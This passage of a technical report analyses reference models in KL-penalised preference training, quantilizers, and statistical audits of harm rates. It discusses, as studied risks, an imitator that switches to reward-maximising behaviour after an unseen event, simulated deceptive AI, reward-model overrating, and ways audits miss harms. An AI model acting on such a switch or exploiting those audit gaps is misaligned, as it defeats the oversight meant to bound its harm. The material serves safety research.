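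Xiong, Shi and colleagues (2024) compare the two kinds of reference most directly in *Building Math Agents with Multi-Turn Iterative Preference Learning*. They fine-tuned a 7-billion-parameter Gemma model to solve mathematics problems with a Python interpreter, then trained it in three rounds of DPO. For each problem, they sampled 20 solutions from the current model and 10 from the previous round's model, then trained on a pair of one correct and one incorrect solution. The table gives the percentage of problems solved after the last round.

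| Reference | β | Grade-school problems | Competition problems |
|---|---|---|---|
| Supervised fine-tuning only | none | 77.5 | 46.1 |
| Fixed | 0.1 | 79.9 | 48.0 |
| Moving | 0.5 | 82.8 | 49.7 |
| Moving | 0.1 | 83.9 | 51.2 |
| Moving | 0.01 | 81.7 | 50.1 |

At β = 0.1, the gain over supervised fine-tuning was more than twice as large with the moving reference. Xiong and colleagues suggest this is because a mathematics reward, which checks the final answer, is more reliable than one for good conversation, so there is less reason to limit how far training moves the model. They also suspect that variety matters less in mathematics because correct solutions are concentrated in a small part of what the model could write. They expect the opposite for tasks outside the training data, where a stronger penalty is known to reduce forgetting.

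The moving reference had a drawback even within mathematics. The model's solutions quickly became less varied, but DPO needs both good and bad solutions to compare. When Xiong and colleagues drew all 30 solutions from the current model, accuracy on competition problems stopped improving in the third round and ended at 49.5%. Drawing a third of them from the older model raised accuracy to 51.2%. The training also taught the model little that was new, since with more than 16 attempts per problem it solved about as many problems as the untrained model.

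The gains at NVIDIA were larger but harder to attribute. The final model beat its starting point by 14.7 percentage points on mathematics, 13.9 on programming and 54.8 on logic puzzles, but these gains came from the whole recipe, including new data, new penalties and more samples. The end of the first run provides better evidence for the reset. When the team continued that run without a reset, the score on competitive programming problems dropped suddenly, whereas the second run, with a reset and otherwise unchanged settings, kept improving. However, the reset also cleared the optimizer's state, which may explain some of the difference.

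### What the rounds add up to

Xiong and colleagues describe the two choices as different objectives. With a fixed reference, every round optimizes for the best model near the first one. When the reference moves, each round limits the size of its step, but the steps accumulate, and the series as a whole optimizes reward without any penalty.

The formula for the optimum of a single round, given near the start of this report, shows why. Let π₀ be the first model and r_t the reward in round t. If every round reaches its optimum and its result becomes the next reference, then

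π_t(y) = π_{t−1}(y) · exp(r_t(y)/β) / Z_t.

Writing out π_{t−1} in the same way, then π_{t−2}, and so on back to the first model, gives

π_T(y) = π₀(y) · exp((r₁(y) + … + r_T(y))/β) / (Z₁ · … · Z_T).

The rewards from each round add up in the exponent. If all T rounds use the same reward r, the exponent is T·r/β, the same as for a single round with penalty coefficient β/T. Training for more rounds therefore has the same effect at the optimum as weakening the penalty. As T grows, the model's probability concentrates on the answers with the highest reward, as it would with no penalty.

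With a fixed reference, only the last reward appears in the formula:

π_T(y) = π₀(y) · exp(r_T(y)/β) / Z.

Earlier rounds still help in practice because they supply better samples and more data, but they do not increase how far the penalty allows the model to move from the reference model.

Suppose rewards lie between 0 and 1 and β = 0.5. One round can then multiply an answer's probability by at most e², or about 7.4. Five rounds, each anchored to the model before it, can multiply it by at most e¹⁰, or about 22,000, the same limit as one round at β = 0.1.

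The four replies to a customer's complaint show how this looks from inside the training process. The table uses the same base and β = 2, but each round's result becomes the reference for the next. The last column again assumes that a full refund has a hidden cost of 50.

| Model | Probability of full refund | KL from previous model, in nats | KL from first model, in nats | Expected cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
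| First model | 0.10 | none | 0 | 5 |
| After round 1 | 0.71 | 1.21 | 1.21 | 36 |
| After round 2 | 0.96 | 0.22 | 2.10 | 48 |
| After round 3 | 0.995 | 0.02 | 2.27 | 50 |

With a fixed reference, the expected cost would stay at 36 however many rounds followed. With a moving reference, the KL from the current reference falls from 1.21 to 0.02. A developer who looks only at that KL might conclude that training has become gentler, which is true only because almost nothing is left for it to remove from the model.

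The comparison by Xiong and colleagues does not settle whether moving the reference is better than keeping it fixed and lowering β. Three rounds with a moving reference at β = 0.1 have the same optimum as training with a fixed reference at β = 0.033, but the fixed reference in their table had the full β of 0.1. Their result is good evidence that a weaker total penalty helps in mathematics. Going gradually may well have an advantage too, because the result of actual training depends on the path taken, even when the optimum is the same. At β = 0.01 the model improved most in the first round and gained less afterwards, which Xiong and colleagues attribute to a rapid loss of variety in the solutions it had to learn from.

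Actual training also stops short of the optimum these formulas describe. At β = 0.001 and a reward range of 1, the optimum of a single round could multiply an answer's probability by as much as e¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 10⁴³⁴, so having only 400 steps between replacements of the reference model probably restrained R1-Zero far more than the penalty did. GRPO also rescales the rewards within each group of answers and applies the penalty token by token, while the formula for the optimum assumes a penalty on the whole answer. Zhang and Ba point out that a whole-answer penalty counts all the divergence that follows a token against that token, whereas a token-level penalty counts only the token's own.

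### Ratio limits multiply, KL limits do not add

Developers could in principle limit every round and derive a limit for the whole chain. This works for the largest density ratio. The total ratio of an answer is the product of its ratios in the separate rounds:

π₂(y)/π₀(y) = [π₂(y)/π₁(y)] · [π₁(y)/π₀(y)].

If no ratio exceeds M₁ in the first round or M₂ in the second, no ratio across both rounds exceeds M₁ · M₂. A bound on expected cost therefore holds after any number of rounds, but the multiple in that bound grows exponentially with the number of rounds. If a quantilizer with q = 0.1 selects from the model produced by the five rounds above, its expected cost is at most 10 times that model's, and so at most about 220,000 times the first model's.

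The product is a worst case that only an answer earning a high reward in every round can approach. If each of the five rounds rewards something different, an answer that scores 1 in one round and 0 in the other four becomes at most 7.4 times as likely over all five. The worst case is most realistic when the developer repeats the same reward, as in R1-Zero's 26 stretches, because a flaw in that reward favours the same answers every time.

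KL limits do not combine this way. Suppose an action has probability one in a million under the first model, 0.01 after one round of training and 0.1 after a second, while all other actions keep the same probabilities relative to each other.

| | Probability before | Probability after | KL, in nats | Density ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First round | 0.000001 | 0.01 | 0.08 | 10,000 |
| Second round | 0.01 | 0.1 | 0.14 | 10 |
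| Both rounds together | 0.000001 | 0.1 | 1.06 | 100,000 |

The two rounds cost 0.23 nats between them, but the last model is 1.06 nats from the first, and the costly action is 100,000 times as likely as it was. The reason is that a KL divergence is an average, and the second round changes the distribution over which the average runs:

KL(π₂ ‖ π₀) = KL(π₂ ‖ π₁) + average of log(π₁/π₀) over draws from π₂.

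The first round's own KL takes the last average over draws from π₁. The action has a log ratio of 9.2 but comes up only once in a hundred of those draws, so it contributes 0.09 to the average. Under π₂ it comes up once in ten draws, so the same log ratio contributes 0.92.

Limiting the KL of each round does not limit the total KL. The first round can multiply an action's probability by a huge factor while leaving the action so rare that it barely affects that round's KL, and the second round can then make the action many times more common. The total is bounded if the first round also caps the largest probability ratio. The last term in the equation is then at most the logarithm of that cap, so a first round with a maximum ratio of 7.4 adds at most 2 nats to the second round's KL.

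If a recipe resets the reference model whenever the KL divergence reaches a threshold, the logged KL never goes far above that threshold, because each reset returns it to zero, but the distance from the first model can keep growing. A developer who has kept the first model can measure that distance directly by running that model on the same samples, which takes some extra computation.

### Steps that set no limit

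Most chat models have also been through training that doesn't limit the density ratio, most commonly supervised fine-tuning. Log loss trains the model to match its probabilities to the frequencies in the training examples, so an answer's density ratio is its frequency there divided by its earlier probability, which can be any number. If 1% of the examples contain the action from the last table, fine-tuning would by itself raise the action's probability from one in a million to one in a hundred, and the loss would not penalize this change from the earlier model.

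Reinforcement learning without a penalty sets no limit on the ratio between the tuned model's probability for an answer and the first model's either. At the optimum, the tuned model gives all its probability to the answers with the highest reward. If there is only one such answer and the first model produced it once in a million draws, the ratio is a million.

In practice, reinforcement learning tends to stay closer to its starting point than fine-tuning does. Lambert (2026), in the post-training textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, attributes this to the source of the training text. Reinforcement learning mostly adjusts answers that the model already gives with noticeable probability, whereas fine-tuning trains it on outside text that may be arbitrarily different from anything it would write. R1-Zero, for instance, learned from about 5.3 million answers, 512 per step, so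 an answer with a probability of one in a trillion would almost certainly never have received a direct update unless training had first made it more likely.

Lambert reviews experiments that support the explanation. In one, models learned to navigate city streets from compass directions and were then tested with "left" and "right". On that test, accuracy per step was 80.8% before training, 91.8% after reinforcement learning and 1.3% after fine-tuning. In another, which compared several forms of both methods, the KL from the first model, measured only on the new task, almost fully predicted how much a model forgot of its old tasks. The difference between the methods was explained by whether the model trained on text it had generated itself.

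These results make a large drift less likely, but they concern averages, which reveal little about rare outputs.

Clipping does not provide the missing limit. PPO (proximal policy optimisation), an older form of reinforcement learning, and its descendant GRPO both compare the model with the copy of itself that wrote the current batch of answers. Once the probability of a token in a good answer has risen by more than a set factor, training stops pushing it up for that batch. The factor was 1.4 at NVIDIA and 11 in the first reinforcement learning stage of R1. The probability can still pass that threshold as a side effect of other updates, and the comparison starts afresh with every batch. Even if no token could exceed a factor of 1.4, a 1,000-token answer could become 10¹⁴⁶ times as likely within a single batch.

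The total ratio is the product of the ratios from each step, so if one step has no limit, the total has no bound, however tight the limits on the others. In R1's training, supervised fine-tuning, which had no such limit, came before each of the two stages of reinforcement learning, so limits on those two stages could not bound the total ratio relative to the pretrained model.

NVIDIA's chain is longer still. Its first reference was a small pretrained Qwen model that DeepSeek had fine-tuned on the output of its own model, R1, which had itself been through fine-tuning and resets. A limit can start again after each such step, but it is then relative to the fine-tuned model, which may or may not deserve the same trust as the pretrained one.

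### Designs between a fixed and a moving reference

A moving reference can make losses permanent, while a fixed one can prevent useful changes. Suppose a useful kind of answer had a probability of 0.01 in the first model and fell to one in a million in an early round, though it earns as much reward as its rivals. A penalty relative to the first model would push that probability back up. If the developer has since replaced the reference with the tuned model, the penalty now limits any increase. Even if this kind of answer later earned 1 more than its rivals, the full range of the reward, one round at β = 0.1 could raise its probability to no more than about 0.02.

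Cha and Cho studied this problem in models compressed by distillation, which trains a small model to imitate a large one and tends to drop rare behaviours. In a simulation and a family of small language models, preference training with a compressed model as the reference often failed to produce the desired behaviour, whereas training the larger model first and then compressing it worked. They did not test resetting the reference to the previous tuned model, but a reference taken from a narrowed model also lacks rare behaviours.

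**Mixing the first and latest models.** He, Qu and colleagues (2026), in *Unifying Stable Optimization and Reference Regularization in RLHF*, observe that ordinary PPO already has two anchors. The penalty ties the model to the first model, and clipping ties it to the latest one. As these two drift apart, few models are close to both, and the search has less and less room. He and colleagues replace this double restriction with a weighted sum of two penalties, giving a share α of the weight to the first model and 1 − α to the latest. The optimum of one round is

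π_{t+1}(y) = π₀(y)^α · π_t(y)^(1−α) · exp(A(y)/β) / Z,

where A is the advantage. Subtracting the average reward changes only Z, so r can stand in for A.

Repeating this formula shows what happens over many rounds. Let L_t be the log density ratio between the model after round t and the first model. Then

L_{t+1} = (1 − α) · L_t + r/β − log Z.

Each round multiplies the accumulated departure by 1 − α before adding a new one. The reward's contributions form the series (r/β) · (1 + (1 − α) + (1 − α)² + …), which adds up to r/(αβ). With rewards between 0 and 1, the density ratio therefore cannot exceed e^(1/(αβ)) after any number of rounds. With the mixture as its reference, the model gradually approaches the same optimum that a fixed reference would give with the smaller coefficient αβ.

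He and colleagues compared two versions of this method with ordinary PPO on requests for help, using a large language model as the judge. The judge preferred ordinary PPO's answers to the first model's 80.9% of the time, and preferred those from the two versions with both penalties 88.4% and 90.4% of the time. Since αβ is smaller than β, some of the improvement could come from a weaker penalty for moving away from the first model. But both versions also earned more reward than ordinary PPO at the same KL, which a weaker penalty would not explain.

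**A moving average as the anchor.** Zhang and Ba update the reference a little at a time. Their anchor is a running average of the model's weights:

anchor ← η · anchor + (1 − η) · current model.

The recommended settings are η = 0.99 with an update every 10 steps. The first model's weight in the average then halves about every 690 steps and is below 1% after 5,000 steps.

Their analysis of the training dynamics also shows that such an anchor slows the model without ever stopping it. Consider a single direction in the space of weights and an anchor that moves at every step. Suppose the reward pushes the model by a constant amount g per step, and the penalty removes a fraction c of the gap between the model and the anchor. The gap settles at g/(1 − η + c), and from then on the model moves by

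g · (1 − η) / (1 − η + c)

per step. With η = 0.99 and c = 0.01, that is half the speed it would have without a penalty. With η = 1 the anchor is fixed, and the speed is zero. Under any smaller η, the model keeps moving for as long as the reward keeps pushing, so the distance from the first model has no limit.

Zhang and Ba tested the anchor on a 3-billion-parameter model that answers questions with a search engine. Changing only the anchor raised average accuracy over seven benchmarks from 31.2% to 34.8%. A more precise estimate of the KL penalty then raised it further, to 42.3% when the KL was averaged over the anchor's distribution but only to 36.4% when it was averaged over the trained model's. The method of computing the penalty could therefore matter more than the choice of anchor. On six mathematics benchmarks, the two changes together raised a smaller model's average from 50.3% to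 52.8%.

**Periodic updates.** *Magnetic Preference Optimization* (Wang, Ma and colleagues, 2024) replaces the reference repeatedly to remove its influence on the result. It treats preference training as a game between two models, where a model wins if judges prefer its answer to the other's. The aim is a model that no rival beats more than half the time. Simple training methods cycle around this solution without converging. Adding a penalty for moving away from the reference makes them converge, but to the solution of the penalised game instead of the original one. Wang and colleagues therefore solve the penalised game, make its solution the new reference, and repeat. They prove that each replacement brings the model closer to the solution of the original game, and that the series converges to it.

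The theorem requires only that the first model give every possible answer a probability above zero. Wang and colleagues assume the game has a single solution, so the series of models reaches it from any such start. A first model that gives a harmful answer a probability of 10⁻¹⁰⁰ and one that gives it 0.5 lead to the same final model. This is desirable if the preferences fully capture which answers are good. But if the judges overlook some harm, the first model's low probability of producing it has no effect on the final model.

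The table compares how large the density ratio to the first model can get under each design, assuming that every round reaches its optimum, rewards lie between 0 and 1, and β = 0.5. It omits the moving average, which is applied to the model's weights and has no formula for this maximum.

| Reference | After 1 round | After 5 rounds | After 50 rounds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed | 7.4 | 7.4 | 7.4 |
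| Mixture, α = 0.2 | 7.4 | 830 | 22,000 |
| Replaced every 10 rounds | 7.4 | 7.4 | 22,000 |
| Replaced every round | 7.4 | 22,000 | 3 × 10⁴³ |

After 50 rounds, the mixture and the reference replaced every 10 rounds allow the same maximum ratio. If training continues, the mixture's limit stays the same, while the limit for the replaced reference grows by a factor of 7.4 with each further replacement.

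## Which distribution does a cost bound then refer to?

A cost bound multiplies a limit on the density ratio between the finished system and some base distribution by the base's expected cost. Every stage between human writing and a chat service produces a distribution that could serve as the base. Suppose the finished system is a quantilizer with q = 0.01 that chooses among whole answers from the deployed sampler, meaning the tuned network with its template, system message and decoding settings. The table compares five candidates for the base.

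| Base | Limit on the finished system's density ratio | Grounds for a figure on the base's own cost |
|---|---|---|
| Human behaviour | None known | Records of what people did, for tasks they have done often |
| Pretrained model at T = 1 | None, because fine-tuning sets no limit | Resemblance to human text |
| Supervised fine-tuned model | The product of all later limits, if every later step has one | Measurement with the chat template |
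| Last round's reference | 1/q × that round's limit × the decoding ratio | Measurement, if the developer kept the model |
| Deployed sampler | 1/q, here 100 | Measurement by anyone who can send it prompts |

The limit for the last round's reference is already very loose. In the earlier examples, a KL-penalised round with β = 0.1 could make an answer 22,000 times as likely, and truncation over 1,000 tokens contributed a further factor of 23,000. The quantilizer multiplies this by another 100. The product is about 50 billion, even assuming training reached its optimum.

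Any base with a ratio limit gives a valid bound, so a designer can calculate several and quote the lowest. For harms that people can recognise and count, the deployed sampler will nearly always give the lowest bound. If that sampler produces harm at most 0.03% of the time, the quantilizer does so at most 3% of the time. The last reference would give the same 3% bound only if its harm rate were below 6 in 10 trillion, and confirming that would take about five trillion harmless draws.

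The other bases still matter because counting covers only the harms that someone can recognise. Taylor's theorem also covers unrecognised harms, and for those the designer needs another reason to believe the base is safe, usually that it resembles people.

### The argument for the pretrained model

The argument's premises are that people rarely act catastrophically and that the pretrained model imitates people. If both are true, a sample from the model at temperature 1 has a very small probability of being catastrophic, and a quantilizer multiplies that probability by 1/q.

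In *Quantilizers and Generative Models*, Jermyn considers training a model on human text and prompting it with the words of a good person who is about to explain how they will carry out a task. Jermyn wants a base distribution that one could sample many times without ever getting a bad output, and doubts that this design provides one.

One problem is that the prompt may produce someone who only believes that they are good. It also produces someone of ordinary ability, who is very unlikely to take over the world or to solve problems in quantum chemistry. Asking for an "extremely capable" person improves the work but draws from a different population. A brilliant biologist might invent a beneficial technology that also makes engineered pandemics easier. Most people who have never caused a catastrophe lacked the means to cause one, so we can infer little from their record about people who have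 the means.

Selection moves the system further from ordinary people. Jermyn points out that the best of many samples may come from a simulated biologist more capable than anyone alive, or from a simulated AI pretending to be a human biologist. Drawing 1,000 samples and keeping the best also gives only about ten bits of selection, so Jermyn suspects that a larger model would be a better use of the computing power.

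A reply to the post objects that quantilizers were never supposed to be safer than the underlying generative model, only safer than systems built without one, and expects the factor of 1/q to matter less than unsafe training data. How much the factor matters depends on how common the unsafe behaviour is. If the model simulates a deceptive AI once in a billion draws, a quantilizer with q = 0.01 does so at most once in ten million. At once in a hundred draws, the bound allows the quantilizer to do it every time.

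### Does the model imitate people closely enough?

Pretraining makes KL(human ‖ model) small. This divergence averages over what people do, so it heavily penalises a model that misses human behaviour but barely penalises one that adds a little inhuman behaviour. Cohen and colleagues prove that a small KL(human ‖ model) and a tight KL limit between the agent and the model together guarantee nothing about the distance between the agent and the human.

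Suppose a trusted person never presses a certain button, and a model of that person presses it once in 1,000 draws. KL(human ‖ model) is only 0.001 nats. If pressing the button earns the highest score, a quantilizer with q = 0.01 presses it 10% of the time. This is 100 times the model's rate, which is exactly the factor of 1/q that the cost bound allows. No such bound holds relative to the person, because the person's rate is zero.

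*Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?* (2024) bounds the squared Hellinger distance between the demonstrator and the model, which lets us estimate how much inhuman behaviour can remain. This distance is the sum of (√p − √m)² over all outputs, where p is the demonstrator's probability of an output and m is the model's. If the demonstrator is one of a million candidate models and there are a million demonstrations, the distance is at most 0.000034 with 95% confidence. Outputs that the demonstrator never produces add their whole probability m to the sum, so the model may still produce them up to about once in 30,000 draws. A quantilizer with q = 0.01 could raise that rate to about once in 300.

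Cohen and colleagues also argue that an ideal imitator would allow one kind of inhuman behaviour. Their imitator considers every computable hypothesis about the demonstrator and gives each a prior weight of 2 to the power of minus its length in bits. One hypothesis is that the demonstrator acts normally until some event E occurs, and then maximises reward. It needs only Δ more bits than the hypothesis that the demonstrator always acts normally, to describe the event, the reward and a search procedure. The two make identical predictions until E happens, so no amount of data can distinguish them. After E, the imitator therefore gives reward-maximising behaviour a probability of at least about 2^(−Δ). An agent with a KL limit can switch to that behaviour by using about Δ bits of the limit once, and can then continue indefinitely without using any more.

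More training data barely helps, because simple events that have never happened before keep occurring. Cohen and colleagues compare this to self-driving cars, which still encounter unprecedented road conditions despite enormous datasets.

The argument is less worrying for a quantilizer than for an agent with a large KL limit. At q = 0.01, a quantilizer can multiply a probability by at most 100, or 6.6 bits. If Δ were 20 and the imitator gave the switch a probability of exactly 2^(−20), about one in a million, the quantilizer would make the switch at most once in 10,000 cases. A program that contains a search procedure probably needs far more than 20 bits, which would make the risk negligible. But the theorem gives only a lower bound on the imitator's probability, so it can't establish that the risk is small.

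Language models are not ideal imitators, so Cohen and colleagues ran an experiment with pretrained Mixtral-8x7B. An agent played a teacher, the pretrained model played the student, and a classifier rewarded the agent for positive sentiment in the student's replies. Training held the agent's KL divergence from the pretrained model to 10 or 20 nats over a whole 256-token transcript.

The agents learned to say nothing, the student then said nothing either, and an empty reply earned a neutral score of 0.5. Most of the KL divergence came from the first few turns, because the pretrained model itself predicts more silence once a transcript contains several silent turns. GPT-3.5 Turbo judged the pretrained model the better teacher in 85% of comparisons with the 10-nat agents and 89% with the 20-nat agents.

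Ten nats is a factor of about 22,000. Cohen and colleagues find it implausible that even one real conversation in 22,000 has a teacher who keeps ignoring a student, so the agent probably diverged much more from people than from the model of people. The only harm was rudeness, and a quantilizer with q = 0.01 stays within 4.6 nats of its base. The experiment is still good evidence against the imitation premise, because the agent reached inhuman behaviour with only a small divergence from the pretrained model.

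### Bases designed for caution

Cohen and colleagues propose keeping the KL limit but changing the imitator. Their pessimistic imitator keeps a set of the hypotheses that best explain the demonstrations, and gives each action the lowest probability that any of them gives it. If the set includes the correct hypothesis about the demonstrator, no action gets more probability than the demonstrator would give it. A limit on the probability ratio relative to this imitator then also holds relative to the demonstrator, which isn't guaranteed with an ordinary pretrained model.

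The lowest probabilities add up to less than one, and the remainder is the probability that the system asks a human for help. In theory, these requests become rarer over time. Nobody yet knows how to compute such an imitator for language, and Cohen and colleagues are reluctant to substitute a handful of trained models where a catastrophe is possible.

*Consensus Sampling for Safer Generative AI* (Kalai, Kalai and Zamir, 2025) applies a similar idea to k existing models, of which at least s are safe, though nobody knows which. The program picks a model at random, draws an answer from it and computes the answer's probability under all k models. It accepts the answer with a probability equal to the average of the s lowest of these probabilities divided by the average of all k. After R rejections it returns nothing. For any prompt and any definition of harm, the program's risk is at most R times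 the average risk of the s safest models.

Suppose one of three models has a hidden fault and gives a harmful answer half the time, while the other two give it once in a million draws. With s = 2 and R = 10, the program returns that answer at most once in 100,000 runs, whereas best-of-10 on the faulty model alone could return it almost every time. However, even harmless language models often assign very different probabilities to the same long answer, and the program then usually returns nothing. It also doesn't protect against a fault that all the models share, which is a real possibility if they were trained on much the same text.

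A designer who trusts one model can also enforce the ratio limit while the system writes. *Anchored Decoding* (2026) gives each answer a total budget K for the logarithm of its density ratio to a designated safe model. At every token, the program subtracts the largest log ratio that its adjusted probabilities allow and carries the remainder forward. No complete answer can then be more than e^K times as likely as under the safe model, whatever training the main model has had. This would supply the missing ratio limit for a pretrained or fine-tuned base. But a ratio limit of 100 makes K only 4.6 nats for the whole answer, an average of 0.0046 nats per token over 1,000 tokens, so the system could depart from the safe model in only a few places.

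### A tuned model as the base

A tuned model is probably less harmful than a pretrained one in ordinary use, because its developers trained it to decline harmful requests. Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026) say in *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* that such training has significantly reduced harmful outputs, but they measured only tuned models, so they do not estimate the size of the reduction. A designer can also measure a tuned model's cost with the same template that the finished system uses.

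The argument against using a tuned model as the base distribution is that reward training has already made the answers that the reward overrates more likely. The harms that remain may therefore be ones that a similar score would also miss. In the table's invented example, the quantilizer's score misses the same harms as the training reward and ranks them at the top.

| | Pretrained base | Tuned base |
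|---|---|---|
| Harmful answers that the score ranks low | 1% | 0% |
| Harmful answers that the score ranks highest | 0.1% | 0.3% |
| Total harm rate of the base | 1.1% | 0.3% |
| Upper limit after quantilizing, q = 0.01 | No limit below 100% | 30% |
| Actual harm rate after quantilizing | 10% | 30% |

The tuned base has the lower harm rate and the tighter bound, but it leads to the more harmful system. The bound is still correct, but it describes a worst case, and reward training has moved the tuned model into it.

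Carey assumes a limit k on the base's hidden losses because a good teacher will still demonstrate what the instructions leave out. For example, a shop assistant whose instructions never mention honesty is usually honest anyway. A tuned model inherits some of this unstated restraint from human text, but reward training does nothing to preserve it in behavior the reward doesn't measure, which is a further reason for caution.

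Carey also shows that quantilizing is not always the best choice, even with a good base. If hidden benefits can be as large as c, the guarantee falls by a further c·(1 − q)/q, which is 99c at q = 0.01. If hidden benefits have no limit but hidden losses do, either plain imitation or plain optimisation has a better guarantee than quantilizing. If neither has a limit, only imitation has any guarantee. Quantilizing therefore suits narrow tasks, where an unusual answer can do unexpected harm but little unexpected good.

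Errors in the score can also cancel the benefit of selection. Kwa and colleagues write the score as the true value plus an error, and consider only answers that score above a threshold, as a quantilizer does. If the error is independent of the true value and has a sufficiently heavier tail, the average true value of the selected answers falls back to the base distribution's average as the threshold rises. This happens because an extreme score is more likely to reflect an extreme error than an excellent answer. If the tails are light enough and the true value has no upper limit, stricter selection keeps raising the average true value.

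A simple example has the same pattern. Let true value follow a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, and let the score be exact except for one answer in 1,000, which it overrates by 100 points.

| q | Share of selected answers that the score overrates | Average true value |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.1% | 0 |
| 0.1 | 1% | 1.74 |
| 0.01 | 10% | 2.43 |
| 0.001 | 100% | 0 |

If reward training raised the share of overrated answers from one in 1,000 to one in 100, a quantilizer with q = 0.01 would select only overrated answers.

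The two reward models that Kwa and colleagues tested appeared to have light tails. The researchers also searched for token strings that one of the reward models overrated. The best string they found had a probability of about one in 10^582 under the chat model Llama 2, so no practical quantilizer would draw it. Sampling from a language model thus protects well against overrated gibberish. Fluent answers that a reward model overrates are a greater danger, and light tails may not be enough to guard against them. The favourable theorem assumes that errors are independent of true value, and Kwa and colleagues doubt that this holds in practice. Even light-tailed errors that average zero can stop selection from finding the best answers if the errors are large only among mediocre ones.

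On balance, the deployed sampler is the better base for harms that people can recognise, because a designer can measure them and knows the ratio exactly. For harms that nobody can recognise, the initial case for a pretrained model is stronger, but it is still weak and does not carry over to a tuned system without an enforced ratio limit.

### Auditing the deployed sampler

Suppose a designer draws 10,000 prompts at random from the expected traffic, samples one answer to each independently, and finds no harmful answers. If the true harm rate is p, the chance of this result is (1 − p)^10,000, which falls to 5% at p = 0.03%. The designer can therefore say with 95% confidence that the rate is below about 0.03%. *Sound Probabilistic Safety Bounds for Large Language Models* (Nazeri, Schmuck and colleagues, 2026) uses a two-sided version of this calculation, which gives 0.037%.

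A quantilizer with q = 0.01 on this base can only be bounded at 3%. To promise a rate below one in a million, the designer would need to show that the base rate is below one in 100 million, which takes about 300 million draws, all harmless.

The designer could also audit the finished system. Best-of-100 has the same cost bound as the quantilizer, and producing 10,000 answers with it takes a million draws. If all 10,000 answers are harmless, the finished system's harm rate is below 0.03%. If the designer instead checks all million draws and finds no harm, the base rate is below 0.0003%, and multiplying by 100 gives the same 0.03% bound for the finished system. The base audit requires judging 100 times as many answers, but its result holds for every scoring model, including ones the designer adopts later, while an audit of the finished system covers only the scoring model in use at the time.

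People can't read a million answers, so another model usually has to judge them, and its mistakes limit how low a harm rate the audit can establish. Lamb, Torr and Rudner (2026), in *Tight PAC-Bayes Generalisation Guarantees for Large Language Model Judges*, derive upper limits on how often such a judge is wrong about answers from a particular system. If the limit is 5%, the harm rate could be about 5% even when the judge flags nothing, because it may have missed every harmful answer. A quantilizer with q = 0.01 then has no useful bound, however many answers the judge has checked.

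**Rare and very large costs.** The cost bound concerns how often harm occurs multiplied by how bad it is, and the audit limits only how often it occurs. MIRI's example of a hidden cost is a trading agent that accidentally causes a market crash. If the base distribution causes a crash once in a million draws and each crash costs $1 billion, the expected cost is $1,000 per draw, but a sample of 10,000 draws would contain no crash 99% of the time. The quantilizer's expected cost could be 100 times that, or $100,000 per draw.

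One reply to Jermyn's post objects that the guarantee disappears if the hidden cost has no upper limit. The theorem itself requires only that the cost be non-negative and have a finite average under the base distribution. But without an upper limit, no number of harmless draws can bound that average from above, so the objection is right in practice.

The 0.03% is an average over the audited traffic, so it may not hold when the mix of prompts changes. Suppose one kind of prompt makes up a thousandth of that traffic and leads to harm 10% of the time. The audit would find no harm 37% of the time. If such prompts later make up half the traffic, the base's harm rate is at least 5%, and the quantilizer's bound exceeds 100%.

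Small changes in wording can have a similar effect. Angell and colleagues had a model reword 309 harmful requests 25 times each, without any attempt to trick the target models. For one request, the worst rewording raised the estimated probability that Microsoft's Phi-4 would give a harmful answer from 5 in a trillion to 1.5 in 1,000.

Small probabilities of harmful answers can be estimated by sampling from a version of the model steered towards such answers, then weighting each harmful answer by its probability under the original model divided by its probability under the steered one. This matched the estimates from ordinary sampling with 10 to 20 times fewer draws. The method needs access to the model's weights, and it can miss harms that the steered model rarely produces.

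Angell and colleagues then used estimates from 30% of the reworded requests to predict the worst case among the rest, with good accuracy. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (2025) similarly extrapolates from test queries to the much larger number that a deployed system receives. Both methods assume that future prompts will resemble the tested ones, but an attacker or a new group of users can easily send prompts that don't.

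Nazeri and colleagues sampled one model's answers to a single prompt at two temperatures. They found no harmful answers at 0.7 and four at 1.0. An audit at 0.7 would have missed a harm that someone could expose by raising the temperature.

Greedy decoding can hide even more. Angell and colleagues sent 313 harmful requests to Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. The model gave harmful answers to 1.6% of them with one greedy answer per request. With 10,000 draws per request at temperature 1, it gave at least one harmful answer to 74.0%. For Olmo-3-7B-Instruct, the figures were 0.3% and 17.9%. A quantilizer selects among draws like these, so an audit with greedy decoding provides almost no information about what the quantilizer might choose.

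Nazeri and colleagues also search the tree of possible answers and add up the probabilities of the harmful ones they find, which gives a proven minimum for the harm rate. In one test, sampling 1,000 tokens revealed no harm and gave an upper limit of 4.9% on the harm rate, while a search of the same size proved that the rate was at least 6 in 10 million. Such a search can prove that a base is not perfectly safe, but finding no harmful answers does not prove that it is.

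### What a usable statement has to specify

Lamb and colleagues state that their guarantee for a judge applies only while the weights, decoding procedure, system prompt and prompt distribution of the audited system stay the same. A cost bound needs the same conditions. Its statement should give the full template, including the system message, and identify the exact weights, since a model's name may cover several versions. It should list the temperature, truncation and any penalties, including defaults that the serving software fills in, and describe where the audited prompts came from and when.

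The unit of selection has to be stated just as precisely, because ratios multiply across separate choices, as in Taylor's two games. At q = 0.01, choosing ten answers separately can make a whole conversation 10^20 times as likely as it is under the base distribution. *Quantilal control for finite MDPs*, which extends quantilizing to sequences of decisions, relates its method to repeated games with independent costs. Even when harms add up, a bound on single answers covers a conversation only if it holds for each answer given the conversation so far.

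Finally, the statement has to give the evidence on the base's cost: the number of draws, whether they were independent, who or what judged them, which harms counted, and the largest cost that the designer considers possible. For the audit above, it might read as follows:

> We ran these weights with this template and system message at temperature 1, without truncation. We drew 10,000 prompts at random from customer complaints received in March and sampled one independent reply to each. Trained staff found no reply that met our written definition of harm. With 95% confidence, a quantilizer that selects one whole reply per complaint at q = 0.01 will therefore produce such harm in at most 3% of replies to complaints from the same source. This bound assumes that staff missed no harmful replies. We make no claim about other kinds of harm, other prompts or other settings.
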